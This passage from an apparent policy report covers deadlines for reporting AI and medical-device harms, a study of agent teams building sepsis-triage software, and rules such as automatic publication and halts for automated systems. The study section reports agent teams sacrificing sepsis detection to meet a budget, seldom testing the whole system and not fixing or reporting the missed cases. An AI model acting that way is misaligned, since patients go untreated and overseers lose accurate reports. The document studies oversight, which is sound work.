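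| Rule | What a company or hospital must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious harm to health | 15 days |
| EU medical device law | A death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days |
| US rules for devices on sale | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
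| US rules for hospitals using devices | A death | 10 working days |
| US rules for device trials | An unexpected serious harm | 10 working days |
| US order on automated vehicles | A driverless crash that kills someone or sends them to hospital | 5 days |

Most of these deadlines start when a company or hospital learns of a particular event and has reason to link it to the product. If software raises deaths by 10%, the individual deaths may not look suspicious, so the deadline may never start. European device law comes closest to solving this problem, because it also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents or known side effects.

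The American device rules also apply only to products that the FDA regulates as devices, which may leave out pilots like Utah's.

### Do teams of AI agents raise the alarm?

Developers may hope that AI agents assigned to monitoring will report problems that people would keep quiet about. In a related experiment, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026, *Aligning AI Teams*) asked Anthropic's models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

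The agents were meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Software built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than software built by one agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two others, and no more than five with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's general ability did not predict how safely its teams would work.

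In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, so they noticed the missed cases less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. Adjusting for these differences shrank the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to four. This suggests that no agent in the team took responsibility for the work as a whole, though the adjustment cannot prove it.

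Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager was not enough either, perhaps because an agent that never tests the whole system has nothing to report. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

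The experiment is only indirect evidence about automated monitors, because its agents built software from stored records instead of monitoring a live service, and all the models came from one company. It does suggest that before relying on a team of monitoring agents, a developer could test them by planting a fault visible only in the combined data and seeing whether any agent reports it.

### Rules that force a warning upward

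In the Robodebt and Cruise cases, the people who knew of the problem did not pass on what they knew, so better statistics would not have stopped Robodebt or made Cruise more candid. Some rules could make a warning depend less on such people's willingness to speak.

One option is automatic publication, which would require the operator to report on fixed dates how many people had used the system, how many had died or complained, and how much data was missing. The Royal Commission also recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions available to independent experts, who could have spotted Robodebt's averaging at once. The objection is that publishing results by arm would undo the secrecy that protects a trial. Publishing only the total for both arms would help preserve that secrecy, but a large harm would still show. If 100 deaths are expected in each arm and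 the system raises deaths in its arm by half, the total will be about 250 instead of 200. Revealing a harm that large is probably worth the damage to the trial. Smaller changes in the total would mostly be due to chance, and newspapers might report them as scandals.

Authority to run the system could also expire unless safety data arrive and officials renew it. Utah, for example, could agree to extend its agreement with Doctronic only after receiving a count of deaths and hospital admissions. But death records can take more than a year to arrive, as they did in SPOT, so patients could lose a useful service because a registry was slow. Officials might accept poor data to avoid this. Letting only the authority to enrol new people expire would reduce both problems.

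Independent access to data would address concealment most directly. Cruise's regulators needed the car's recording, and Robodebt's Ombudsman needed the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice, which officials withheld. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, stronger powers to demand information, and a body to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. But wider access puts patients' privacy at risk, and outsiders with good information may still lack the power to stop a pilot. Utah's medical licensing board could ask the state to suspend its pilot, but the state was free to refuse.

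The strongest rule would halt the system without a minister's decision. A regulator or monitoring committee would pause it when deaths crossed a boundary set in advance, and the minister could restart it only by publishing reasons. The American rule for medical device trials is weaker because the sponsor judges whether a risk is unreasonable. A sponsor who decides that an unexpected effect poses such a risk must end the affected part of the trial within five working days of deciding, and within 15 working days of first hearing about the effect.

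An automatic halt would sometimes withdraw a harmless service, though pausing only new enrolment, as suggested earlier, would ease this problem. Critics can also fairly object that unelected experts would be overriding an elected government, but the minister would keep the final say. The rule would still need independent data. Robodebt paused in January 2017 and an outside investigator examined it, but it started again because officials had misled him.
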